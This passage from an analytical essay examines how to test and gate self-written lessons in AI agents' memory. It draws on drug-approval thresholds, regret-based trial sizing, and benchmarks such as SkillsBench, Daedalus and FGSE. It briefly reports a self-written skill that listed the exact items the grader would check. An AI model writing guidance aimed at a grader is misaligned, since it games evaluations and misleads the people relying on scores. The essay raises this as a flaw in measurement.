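| 0.5 hours | 18% to 74% | 60% to 98% |
| 1 hour | 29% to 65% | 66% to 98% |
| 2 hours | Never | 77% to 97% |

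When H is 95 hours and the prior chance is 20%, the test is useless even if it takes no time, because the operator should reject the lesson whether or not it passes. A stricter test could still help, as could two tests on separate sets of fresh cases, since passing both would raise the odds from 1:4 to 64:1. After one pass, the chance that the lesson helps is 80%, and the second test is worth running if it takes less than 2.25 hours. If both kinds of error lose the same number of hours, the second test is worth running only if it takes less than 0.15 hours, because storing the lesson after one pass is already a good decision.

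Both B and H grow with the number of times agents will use a lesson. If one lesson in five helps and B and H are both 5 hours, the operator should spend at most 0.6 hours on the first test. If agents will use the lesson a hundred times as often, the limit is 60 hours. The operator therefore has good reason to take only a quick look at advice about an obscure file format before storing or discarding it, but to test carefully a lesson that agents will read before every task. For new ideas whose true effects follow a normal curve, *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the value of an experiment and, under certain assumptions about costs, a simple rule for its best size.

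### A different threshold for each disease

The best-known attempt to calculate an alpha from costs concerns drug approval. The customary limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is 2.5% in a test that looks only for improvement. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that the best limit is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer but 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

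An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), also titled *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method. It estimates the harm from rejecting an effective drug using the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on US figures for deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. It estimates the harm from approving an ineffective drug as the average severity of side effects from medical treatment, which is 0.07 on the same scale. The model also includes the harm to trial participants who take an ineffective drug and to everyone else while they wait for an effective one. It assumes that, before the trial, a drug has a 50% chance of being effective.

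Putting those values into H/(B + H) gives a threshold of 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer. The best alpha for prostate cancer is still only 1.2%, because alpha depends on the size of the trial as well as the required certainty. In the model, the best trial size for prostate cancer is 2,414 patients per group, which is large enough to detect 98% of effective drugs even with a strict cutoff. For pancreatic cancer, it is only 1,027 per group, because waiting does more harm.

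The case for varying the threshold is convincing, but the figure for pancreatic cancer is less so. The model counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a drug, which assumes that an effective drug would remove all of it. If the drug removed a tenth, the relevant severity would be 0.07, and the threshold would be about 50%. Respiratory syncytial virus pneumonia, which has that severity and affects a similar number of people, gets a best alpha of 4.5% in the same model.

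The result is also sensitive to the prior. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% rather than 50%, the best alpha rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The FDA would then approve a drug even if patients who took it did very slightly worse in the trial than those who took a placebo. This follows from the assumptions, because the estimated chance of benefit would still be just above the 9% threshold, but a regulator would have to trust those assumptions more than the trial.

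UCLA Anderson Review describes a model by Bravo, Corcoran and Long that accounts for more than severity. Its threshold depends on 14 factors specific to a disease, including whether a better treatment is likely to come up for review soon. An operator could similarly require stronger evidence for a lesson about a website that is due for replacement next month, because there is little time for the lesson's benefits to outweigh the harm of a mistake.

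### How large does a test need to be?

Manski and Tetenov avoid priors. In *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice* (2016), they argue that statistical power is at most loosely connected to choosing good treatments. Power is calculated for only one size of improvement, whereas a patient's loss depends on both the chance of a wrong choice and how much worse the chosen treatment is. Multiplying the two gives the average loss from mistakes, which decision theorists call regret. A wrong choice does little harm when two treatments are nearly equal, and is unlikely when they differ greatly.

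The 2015 working paper, *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, turns this into a sample size. Applied to agents, the operator would run n tasks with a lesson and n others without it, then keep whichever version completed more. If the true difference in completion rates is d, the chance of choosing the worse version is at most e^(−nd²). The regret is at most d times that, and whatever the value of d, this product cannot exceed 1/√(2en). To keep the regret below a chosen limit ε, the operator therefore needs

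n ≥ 1 / (2eε²), or about 0.184 / ε².

For a limit of five percentage points, the formula gives 74 tasks with the lesson and 74 without. The customary test for a five-point improvement needed about 470 tasks, each attempted by both agents. The formula is also cautious, because by the normal approximation the average loss with 74 tasks in each group would never exceed about 1.4 points.

Manski and Tetenov give a medical example with more than two options. In a trial of seven drugs for high blood pressure, a difference of 15 percentage points in the share of patients who reached a target counted as clinically important. Under a version of the formula for several treatments, keeping the average loss below 15 points requires 81 patients per drug.

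The saving comes from tolerating more false acceptances. A lesson that makes no difference has about a 50% chance of winning such a comparison, because the method gives the old version no advantage. That is reasonable if accepting a useless lesson does no harm, but not if hundreds of them will fill the agent's prompt. The measured outcome must also include side effects. A completion rate that ignores duplicate payments would make the choice between the two versions look far less important than it is.

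A five-point limit is also too loose for most single lessons. DeepSeek's gain from all of IBM's lessons averages about a twentieth of a point per lesson. If a lesson can't change the completion rate by more than five points, even a random choice about it keeps the regret within five points. Lowering the limit to a twentieth of a point would require about 736,000 tasks in each group. The method is therefore better suited to choosing between two whole memories than to judging single lessons.

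### Many small tests or a few large ones

An operator with more lessons than it can test properly can test a few well or many roughly. Internet companies face this choice with A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. According to *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), the better choice depends on whether most of the total gain comes from typical ideas or from rare, very large successes.

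A few large experiments are better if nearly all good ideas bring small gains, because a small test can't distinguish those ideas from useless ones. If a handful of ideas bring enormous gains, small tests are enough to find them, and testing more ideas increases the chance of including one. Statisticians call such a distribution of gains fat-tailed. Azevedo and colleagues found extremely fat tails in experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, a result that favours trying many ideas.

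At IBM's level of noise, a paired test of 115 tasks with an alpha of 5% has about an 80% chance of accepting a lesson that adds ten points. If one lesson in 50 adds ten points and the rest do nothing, an operator could test all 50 with 5,750 tasks. The valuable lesson would probably pass, along with two or three useless ones, and a second test could separate them. But if the good lessons add only one point, each would pass the 115-task test 8% of the time, barely more often than the 5% for a useless lesson. A single test able to detect a one-point gain needs nearly 12,000 tasks.

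Bing's results don't show which situation an agent's operator is in. IBM's experiments measured the combined gain from many lessons, which could come from a few excellent lessons or from many small improvements. If many tasks fail for the same reason, small tests would be a sensible start, because one correct lesson could fix all of those tasks.

### Belief without costs in an agent's memory

*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) applies part of this reasoning to agents. Its system, BEAM, stores new lessons without an acceptance test and estimates the probability that each will help with the current task. Each estimate is a range of plausible values, so BEAM can distinguish a lesson that succeeded in its only attempt from one that succeeded in 97 of 100. BEAM finds six lessons similar to the task, draws a random value from each lesson's range, and gives the agent up to three of them,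 chosen by the values drawn and by similarity to the task. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives uncertain lessons a chance to be tried.

BEAM tests which lessons helped by repeating a completed task with one lesson removed each time. If the agent succeeds with a lesson and fails without it, the lesson gains credit. If the reverse happens, it loses the same amount. BEAM does not weight errors by the harm they cause, so a wrong exam answer and a duplicate payment would count equally. It also has no threshold of the form H/(B + H).

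On five sets of exam questions and programming tasks, BEAM averaged 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 49.5% for the best rival memory system and 48.2% without memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 54.6%, 52.1% and 48.6%. BEAM also chose the best of three attempts, which could explain part of its advantage, but it stayed ahead on two of the test sets when three rival systems had the same number of attempts and the same judge. These results support tracking uncertainty, but they aren't evidence about expensive errors. Repeating an exam question is harmless, but repeating a payment to see which lesson mattered would cause the problem the operator wants to avoid.

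The costs of error would be easy to add. A simple version counts only results and starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely. One success in one attempt then gives a 67% chance that the lesson will help next time, and 97 successes in 100 give a 96% chance. Both lessons clear a 50% threshold, but only the second clears the 95% threshold for payments. The starting assumption is itself a judgement, because it gives an untested lesson a 50% chance of helping.

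### Who chooses the numbers?

The main objection to this approach is that people can disagree about every number in it, and anyone who wants a lesson accepted can choose numbers that favour it. A team that puts the chance of benefit at 60% and the possible harm at 5 hours can store a payment lesson without any test. A sceptic who says 20% and 95 hours would require a result 76 times as likely from a helpful lesson as from a useless one. Manski and Tetenov point out that Bayesian statisticians, who combine prior probabilities with new data, have long struggled to explain how to choose a prior.

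Drug regulation has the same conflict of interest, since a company knows more about its drug than the FDA does and profits from approval. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) therefore considers the applicant's incentives when setting the limit, alpha. Suppose trials cost $50 million, the paper's cautious estimate, and approval would bring in $1 billion. A company that knows its drug is useless can still expect to profit from running them if alpha is above 5%. A company with less to gain has less reason to try, and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) suggests that the FDA might loosen the limit for less lucrative drugs. This reasoning would matter for agents if vendors earned money for each lesson that entered a customer's memory.

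Supporters reply that a fixed 5% level contains the same judgements without stating them. In the example above, a result exactly at the cutoff multiplies the odds that a lesson helps by 2.7. If one lesson in five helps, accepting a lesson with that result makes sense only if a false acceptance is no more than about two thirds as harmful as a false rejection. An operator who uses 5% for payment lessons is acting as if that were true, perhaps without realizing it. In a similar calculation for drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the conventional 2.5% limit with 90% power would be the best choice for a mild disease with a severity of 0.02 that affects about 17,500 people. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

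Some critics of Rudner want testers to report only the probability and leave acceptance to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability already means accepting a claim about how strong the evidence is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the criticism of Rudner's argument but revives his conclusion by strengthening both parts of the argument. The dispute matters little for a memory gate, because the software has to either store the lesson or discard it. Testers can still measure the effect while somebody else sets the costs of error, which makes manipulation harder. Montazerhodjat and Lo similarly propose that a board including patients advise on costs, while FDA officials alone make the decision.

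The prior can also have a better basis than opinion. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials describes it as information from before the study, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses that description. An operator who has tested many lessons has such information. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain how a company can use the results of many past experiments to improve its estimate for each one, since some apparent winners were merely lucky. Such an estimate becomes unreliable if a new model starts writing the lessons.

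*Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial* (2023) recommends that companies and regulators agree on the thresholds while they design the trial, and notes that the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. The operator of an agent can likewise record B, H and the prior before testing begins, then calculate how far each would have to change to reverse the decision. For the payment lesson that passed one ordinary test, the operator would find that acceptance requires a prior of at least 54%. A reviewer who doubts that half of such lessons help would have a specific reason to ask for another test.

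## How often are untested lessons useless or harmful?

Suppose a model writes 100 lessons, of which 80 help and 20 are useless. A test with an alpha of 5% and a power of 80% would keep about 64 good lessons and one useless one. It would discard 16 good lessons to remove 19 useless ones, and the operator would have to pay for the test runs. If only 20 of the 100 help, storing everything would keep 80 useless lessons, while the same test would keep only about four of them. People who store first tend to assume something like the first case, and people who test first something like the second. The share of lessons that help is also the prior needed to set a threshold based on costs.

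Researchers have mostly measured how an agent's self-written lessons affect its results overall, without counting how many lessons help or hurt. Some sets of lessons lowered an agent's success rate by more than 12 percentage points, while others raised it by about 16.

### Lessons written before any attempt

The worst results come from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 87 tasks across eight fields. Tasks include estimating flood risk and building a spreadsheet, and a program grades the finished work. The lessons are skills, which are folders of instructions that may also contain code. For the self-written skills, an agent inspected the task and its files and wrote a guide, but was told not to solve the task. The agent then attempted the task in a fresh session with only that guide.

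All three agents tested with skills they wrote themselves scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 fell from 43.0% to 34.9%, Codex with GPT-5.5 from 46.8% to 35.5%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.0% to 24.5%. Human-written skills raised the same agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. A few runs with self-written skills are missing, but even if all of them had succeeded, each agent would still have lost about seven points or more.

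It is less clear that bad advice caused the losses. Li and colleagues examined only a few runs, chosen for their extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the guide. If those runs are typical, most of the 11-point losses must come from something else in the set-up, because a guide can't mislead an agent that hasn't read it. Claude Code wrote the guide and solved the task within the same trial, and on one task, writing the guide used up the trial before the solver had produced anything.

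Some guides misled the agents that read them. One stated flatly that a 3D scan used millimetres and included a script to convert the units. In both attempts at the task, the agent followed the guide and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. But this example is debatable, because the team later changed the grader to accept the millimetre interpretation too. The guide that most clearly helped is also suspect, because it listed the exact items the grader would check.

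Self-written skills did much less harm in an earlier edition of the benchmark, which had 86 tasks in 11 fields. Jiang and colleagues cite an average loss of 1.3 points from these skills and a gain of 16.2 from human-written ones. The benchmark team has since replaced the task format, because the old one could run only one session and the current test of self-written skills needs two. If the earlier agents wrote their skills and solved the tasks in the same session, they could still see their own reasoning and didn't have to find a separate guide. This may explain the smaller loss, but the tasks and at least some of the models also changed.

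Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*, largely avoided the problem of unread guides. They tested nine models on investment tasks such as constructing a portfolio or finding breaches of a client's rules. In one condition, the agent had to write one to three short guides before answering and then reload them, which it did in 97.7% of cases. The average score was 37.1 out of 100, compared with 36.6 without guides. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.1. (These figures exclude one model that scored zero throughout.)

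The guides had almost no effect on average, although they doubled the median number of tokens per task. The effect ranged from a loss of 4.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a gain of 6.8 for GPT-4.1. Every agent had a limit of 12 turns, so writing a guide left fewer turns for the task.

Human-written skills added 16.2 points in this study, but that figure overstates their benefit because they came with working calculation tools that the agents without skills lacked. The human-written skills in *SkillsBench* also had an advantage, because the team chose high-quality skills and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents had the human-written skills. The largest fall was only four runs out of 54, which could easily be chance.

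### Lessons written after an attempt

The writers in both studies had to guess what would go wrong, because they had not yet attempted the task. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, tested how much attempting tasks first helps. Their system builds a memory for an agent in an unfamiliar environment by inventing practice tasks. They added the system's parts one at a time and measured each version on AppWorld, where the agent completed 44.3% of tasks without a memory.

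In the simplest version, a model explored the applications and wrote down advice. This lowered the completion rate to 35.7%, and spreading the exploration over 90 sessions brought it only to 38.7%. The rate rose to 54.5% when a second agent attempted practice tasks and the lessons came from records of those attempts. Nobody had tested these lessons, but they were 15.8 points better than the advice from exploration alone and cheaper to produce, at $47 compared with $92.

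The next version tested each lesson by using it. After a failed attempt, a model wrote a lesson and the agent tried the same practice task again from the start. If the agent failed again, the model revised the lesson. The system kept a lesson once the agent had succeeded three times in a row with it, and gave up after eight failures in total. The completion rate rose by another 4.5 points, to 59.0%.

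This is fairly weak evidence for testing. The published standard errors are 2.8 and 1.4 points, so the 4.5-point difference could be due to chance. The new version revised lessons as well as testing them, and either change could have produced the gain. The cost of building the memory rose from $47 to $210, though later improvements reduced it to $110.

In this version, 87% of the practice sessions ended with an accepted lesson, but a useless lesson can be accepted by chance. Suppose the agent succeeds at a practice task half the time, whatever advice it gets. After each of its first seven failures, it has a one-in-eight chance of the three straight successes needed for a lesson to be accepted. After the first failure, then, the chance that the system eventually accepts a lesson is 1 − (7/8)⁷, or about 61%, even if every version of the lesson is useless. A rule that required only one success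 would accept even more useless lessons.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also drew lessons from attempts, using GPT-5.5 on 75 of the *SkillsBench* tasks. The agent first tried each task without skills. If it succeeded, it turned the record of that attempt into a skill, checked the skill, and then repeated the task five times with it. The average score rose from 46.95% to 53.42%. Codex and Claude Code, running on the same model, gained 2.7 and 1.8 points from their own skills.

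The MUSE agent produced skills for only 47 tasks, and Lin and colleagues counted the other 28 as zero. The published averages imply that the agent had also scored zero on those 28 tasks without skills, so counting them as zero did not put it below its baseline. Human-written skills raised its score on them to about 24%. The self-written skills therefore made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time, whereas the human-written ones also supplied knowledge it lacked.

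Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the same task may overstate the benefit. A successful attempt can also produce a bad lesson. In a heating-control task, the agent succeeded 80% of the time without a skill and 20% with one. The skill contained a calibration method that had worked in the original run but was sensitive to random variation in the data.

The table compares what the writers had to work with in these studies.

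| What the writer had seen | Check before use | Change from no lessons |
|---|---|---|
| The task and its files (SkillsBench) | None | −8.1 to −11.5 points |
| The task (FinSkillBench) | None | +0.5 |
| The environment (Daedalus, exploration only) | None | −5.6 to −8.6 |
| Attempts at practice tasks (Daedalus) | None | +10.2 |
| Attempts at practice tasks (Daedalus) | Three successes in a row | +14.7 |
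| A successful attempt at the same task (MUSE) | Generated tests or a trial run | +6.5 |

The studies used different tasks and models, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the contrast between lessons written before and after an attempt also appears within *Daedalus*, which kept the environment and agent the same. IBM's untested lessons are consistent with this contrast. They were written from completed attempts with automatically checked results, and they did not lower any model's overall score. At least on AppWorld, giving the writer an attempt to learn from seems to matter more than testing the lesson afterwards.

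Lessons drawn from an attempt at a task do not always help. Edy and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank and ACE, two of the systems that store lessons without testing them, on three benchmarks. ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 3.7 points on AppWorld and 6.5 points on a set of customer-service tasks, but lowered it from 31.7% to 19.1% on business workflows. ACE raised it by 16.2 points on AppWorld and 13.0 on the customer-service tasks, but lowered it by 5.4 on the workflows. ACE's loss could be due to chance, but ReasoningBank's is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs. However, Edy and colleagues built only one memory for each system on each benchmark, so ReasoningBank's memory for the workflows may have been unusually bad.

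### Lessons from an unlucky failure

An attempt can also mislead the lesson's writer, because a sensible decision sometimes fails by chance. Nakayashiki measured this effect in the experiment where agents chose between two tools after reading a lesson. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Each agent saw a log of at least 180 runs per tool, which was enough evidence to ignore a single failure. The model wrote its lesson using ReasoningBank's published instructions, with two small changes. Nakayashiki published the plan, the code and the 256 invented tasks before the main experiment, which produced 90,084 valid answers from 11 models.

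After the better tool failed by chance, agents given the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for those given an irrelevant note. When the lesson was written as if the same run had succeeded, the rate was also 0.4%. When the worse tool succeeded by chance, the resulting lesson did almost no harm. Agents chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

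Part of the effect may be reasonable caution. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent, so one failure was no reason to expect another. In those tasks, the lesson's effect of 4.2 points was clearly a mistake. In the other half, the effect was 18.1 points, but some or all of it may have been reasonable because an agent could suspect that the tool was still broken.

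Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known at the time. The second used a single instruction for both successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of agents that chose the worse tool after a chance failure, for the six clearly affected models and for all 11 together.

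| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, judging the decision | Lesson, single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
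| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure when they had read the original lesson. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points.

ReasoningBank's instruction for failures may be part of the cause, because it tells the model to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed," which implies there was something to fix. The results with the single instruction fit this explanation but don't prove it, and neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Every failure in the experiment was uninformative, so a model that learned nothing from failures would have done perfectly. The same instructions might prevent a model from learning that a tool really has broken.

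A reviewer looking for bad recommendations would have had trouble finding the harmful lessons. Of the lessons Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a chance failure, 67% mentioned the worse tool by name, but they never led Opus to choose it. Almost none of Grok 4.7's lessons mentioned the worse tool, yet Grok chose it 10.5% of the time. In the three harmful examples that Nakayashiki prints in full, the lesson recommends switching tools after an error during a run. The agent applied this advice to its first choice in the next run, before any error had occurred. As with IBM's pagination rule, the advice was reasonable in some circumstances, but the agent applied it in others.

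The practical harm in this experiment was small. For two tools in the middle of the reliability ranges, an 11-point rise in bad choices means about three extra failures per 100 runs. The rise occurred only right after a reported failure. When the previous run had succeeded, agents with the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

Real memories could do more or less damage, because each agent in the study read one lesson, once, and named a tool without using it. The same model wrote and read each lesson, so a model's result could reflect how it writes lessons, how it reads them, or both. No agent received a reminder of the failure without advice, so the reminder alone might account for part of the effect. Nakayashiki used Claude for most of the design and analysis, and no outside human reviewer has assessed the study. Claude models were among the least affected, but a fixed rule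 scored the answers, which leaves little room for favouritism.

### What an operator can assume

These studies suggest that an operator should assume a lesson is probably useless until tested if the model wrote it before attempting anything. A whole set of lessons drawn from attempts with reliably checked results will probably help on average, though the workflow results show that such a set can fail badly.

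An average gain doesn't show what share of individual lessons help. *FinSkillBench* reports a gain of 0.5 points. If we assume for simplicity that a helpful guide adds ten points to a task and a harmful one subtracts ten, this could mean that 5% of the guides help and the rest do nothing, in which case storing them all mostly wastes tokens. It could equally mean that 52.5% help and 47.5% do harm, in which case a gate that rejected the harmful guides would raise the average gain to more than five points.

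ZayxShawn's audit did count individual changes, but they were prompt edits for very small models, so the share it found to be false can't serve as a prior for a large agent's lessons about payments or playlists.

No single rate is likely to hold everywhere, because a lesson's value depends on what the agent already knows. In *FinSkillBench*, even the human-written skills did not help models extract standard figures from company accounts, which they could already do fairly well. A lesson's value also depends on which model wrote it. Lin and colleagues gave another agent, Hermes, skills from different writers. The skills from the MUSE agent raised its score by 14.7 points, while the skills from Codex, which covered the same number of tasks, made no difference.

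An operator can at least find out whether untested lessons help or hurt overall in its own setting by comparing the agent's performance with its full memory and with an empty one. Edy and colleagues needed only 70 tasks, each run five times, to detect the 12.6-point loss with ReasoningBank. The test can't identify which lessons are bad, but an operator that finds a loss like this should stop storing untested lessons. If it finds a clear gain, it has some reason to keep storing lessons without testing each one when following them takes little effort and can be undone, at least until the agent's tools or the model that writes the lessons changes.

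## Does a gain on test cases carry over to later use?

Comparing a full memory with an empty one shows how much the lessons help on the test tasks. Later tasks may be different, and the agent may have to find the right lesson among thousands. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a gain remains under such conditions. They used 84 tasks from *SkillsBench*, where the human-written skills often come close to a step-by-step solution.

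Claude Opus 4.6 completed 35.4% of these tasks without skills and 55.4% when instructed to load the skills written for each task. It completed 51.2% when it could choose whether to load them, and 43.5% when the researchers mixed in unrelated skills. When Claude had to search a collection of about 34,000 public skills, it completed 40.1% if the collection included the right ones and 38.4% if it didn't. The gain over working without skills had shrunk from 20 points to three, and a gain that small could be chance. The gain shrank mostly because Claude failed to find and use the right skills while they were still available.

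A gate can't prevent that kind of failure, but it can test whether a lesson works on tasks other than the one that prompted it and whether it hurts performance on tasks where it doesn't apply.

### How FGSE tests a lesson

Tang and colleagues designed their gate, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), to check both. After each task, a model proposes up to three lessons. Each lesson has a scope condition, an instruction, an expected effect and a way to check the result. In one example, the condition is that the user wants a round-trip flight and has given the origin, destination and dates. The instruction is to select round-trip mode and fill in both dates before searching. The expected effect is a search that includes both dates, and a program checks the booking database.

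FGSE then collects 40 test cases and runs the agent on them with and without the lesson. It accepts the lesson only if the results meet all three limits.

| Test cases | Number | Measurement | Default limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the lesson should help | 8 | Average change in score | Gain of at least 3% |
| Boundary cases, which resemble those tasks but could expose a mistake | 16 | Share of cases where the score falls or the expected effect is missing | At most 5% |
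| Tasks the agent already solves | 16 | Average loss of score, with gains counted as zero | At most 1% |

The cases come from an archive of solved tasks, variations on the original task, and tasks that a language model invented. FGSE uses only cases that a program can score. For the flight lesson, a boundary case might be a one-way booking. The published formula, read literally, would count a correct one-way booking as a failure because it has no round-trip search, so the software presumably checks for the effect only where the lesson applies.

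FGSE ranks boundary cases by how likely they seem to expose a mistake. Tang and colleagues report that eight cases chosen this way caught about twice as many bad lessons as eight random ones. Targeting would matter for a fault like the one in IBM's pagination rule. A random sample of 16 of IBM's 168 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of including the one task that the rule is known to have broken. Picking tasks with long lists should improve those odds considerably.

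If a lesson has a large enough gain but fails either of the other limits, FGSE looks for a narrower scope condition that would exclude the failures while keeping most of the successes. If it finds one, it rewrites the condition, builds new sets of cases and repeats the test once. It rejects a lesson that fails again.

### What the boundary cases caught

In one run, FGSE accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons and rejected another 101 even though their gain was sufficient. On average, those 101 failed on 22.8% of their boundary cases and lost 4.9% of the score on tasks the agent had already solved. A gate based only on gain would have stored them too, so lessons with serious side effects could have made up nearly half of its memory.

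Tang and colleagues also removed parts of FGSE one at a time. They called a stored lesson harmful if it lowered the score at all on a separate set of tasks.

| Version | Gain on target cases | Boundary failures | Harmful lessons | AppWorld completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 12.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Without boundary cases | 11.7% | 18.6% | 10.6% | 75.8% |
| Without already solved tasks | 12.2% | 8.9% | 8.1% | 76.9% |
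| Without target cases | 9.8% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 74.9% |
| Without narrowing | 10.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 75.4% |
| With free-form lessons | 9.2% | 16.7% | 11.3% | 72.9% |
| Without later monitoring | 12.5% | 7.4% | 6.5% | 77.2% |

Removing the boundary cases nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons but reduced the average gain on target cases by only 1.2 points. An operator who measured only the gain would hardly have noticed the difference. The effect on completed tasks was also modest, at three points on AppWorld.

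The percentages of harmful lessons may be less precise than they look, because Tang and colleagues don't state how many stored lessons each percentage is based on. If it was about 104 in both versions, 3.6% and 10.6% correspond to four and eleven lessons, a difference that could just about be due to chance.

Full FGSE also did better than ACE in later use. In later cases where the agent applied a stored lesson, the expected effect failed to appear or the score was too low 3.1% of the time with full FGSE, compared with 6.8% with ACE. These cases still came from benchmarks, so they resemble the test cases more closely than a company's future work would.

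The overall scores also need independent confirmation because they are surprisingly high. With FGSE, the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 74.4% of AppWorld tasks, while an ordinary agent with the larger GPT-4o completed 39.5%. IBM's largest gain with a weaker model was about 16 points.

### Can 16 cases support a 5% limit?

One failure in 16 cases is 6.25%, so with the default numbers a lesson meets the 5% limit only if it has no failures. Even then, by the zero-failure formula, its true failure rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

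If a single failure is enough for rejection, accepted lessons should have an average failure rate of zero on these cases, but Tang and colleagues report 1.28%. Their appendix describes averaging the scores from repeated runs of a case, but this doesn't explain the discrepancy. The formula then marks the whole case as either failed or not, so a lesson's smallest possible failure rate above zero is still 6.25%.

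Perhaps they calculated a rate for each of the three random seeds and averaged them. Each lesson would then have 48 results, and two failures would be 4.2%, within the limit. Testing some lessons on 20 or more cases would also explain the discrepancy. The full version's average regression of 1.3% is similarly hard to reconcile with a gate that permits at most 1%. The 1.3% may come from different cases, since accepted lessons averaged 0.60% in the run with 380 candidates.

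FGSE also includes a theorem that guarantees accepted lessons will stay within the three limits on new cases of the same kind. The guarantee holds only if the gate uses confidence bounds, which account for chance in a small sample. The experiments used raw rates instead, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The difference is large. With no failures in n boundary cases, the theorem's upper bound on the failure rate is

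1 − e^(−L/n), where L = ln((n + 1) × m / a).

In this bound, m is the number of lessons under test and a is the error probability allowed for the bound. With three lessons and an overall error probability of 5%, split equally among the three measurements, a is 1.67% and L is about 8.0. Sixteen clean cases then give an upper bound of 39%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 206 clean cases.

The bounds for the other two measurements are even stricter. The theorem's formula subtracts at least 392 percentage points from the gain measured on eight cases, although no gain can exceed 100 points. The regression bound would require 1,375 solved tasks without any loss of score. If the experiments had followed the theorem with 8, 16 and 16 cases, FGSE could not have accepted any lessons.

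Adding more cases would not make the guarantee apply, because the theorem assumes a random sample and FGSE deliberately picks difficult cases. The raw results could therefore overstate the failure rate in later use, since ordinary tasks should cause fewer failures, but they would understate it if the test cases left out the situation in which the lesson goes wrong. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee weakens when later cases differ from the test cases. If a tenth of later boundary cases were of a kind the test never included, a guaranteed maximum failure rate of 5% could rise to 15%.

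Random variation between runs can also make a test that allows no failures reject a harmless lesson. At IBM's level of noise, a lesson that changes nothing would get through 32 boundary and regression cases without an apparent failure only about 4% of the time. The same lesson would meet the gain requirement about a third of the time, because one more win than loss on eight tasks already counts as a 12.5% gain. FGSE accepted 27% of its candidates, so its test runs probably varied much less than IBM's, perhaps because it used matching random seeds where the software allowed it. An operator with a less consistent agent would have to repeat each case and tolerate small drops, or the gate would reject nearly everything.

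### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already learned that a test result can carry over badly to later use. Sepsis is a dangerous response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model raised alerts for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those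 who developed sepsis. About 12% of the alerts were for patients who had it.

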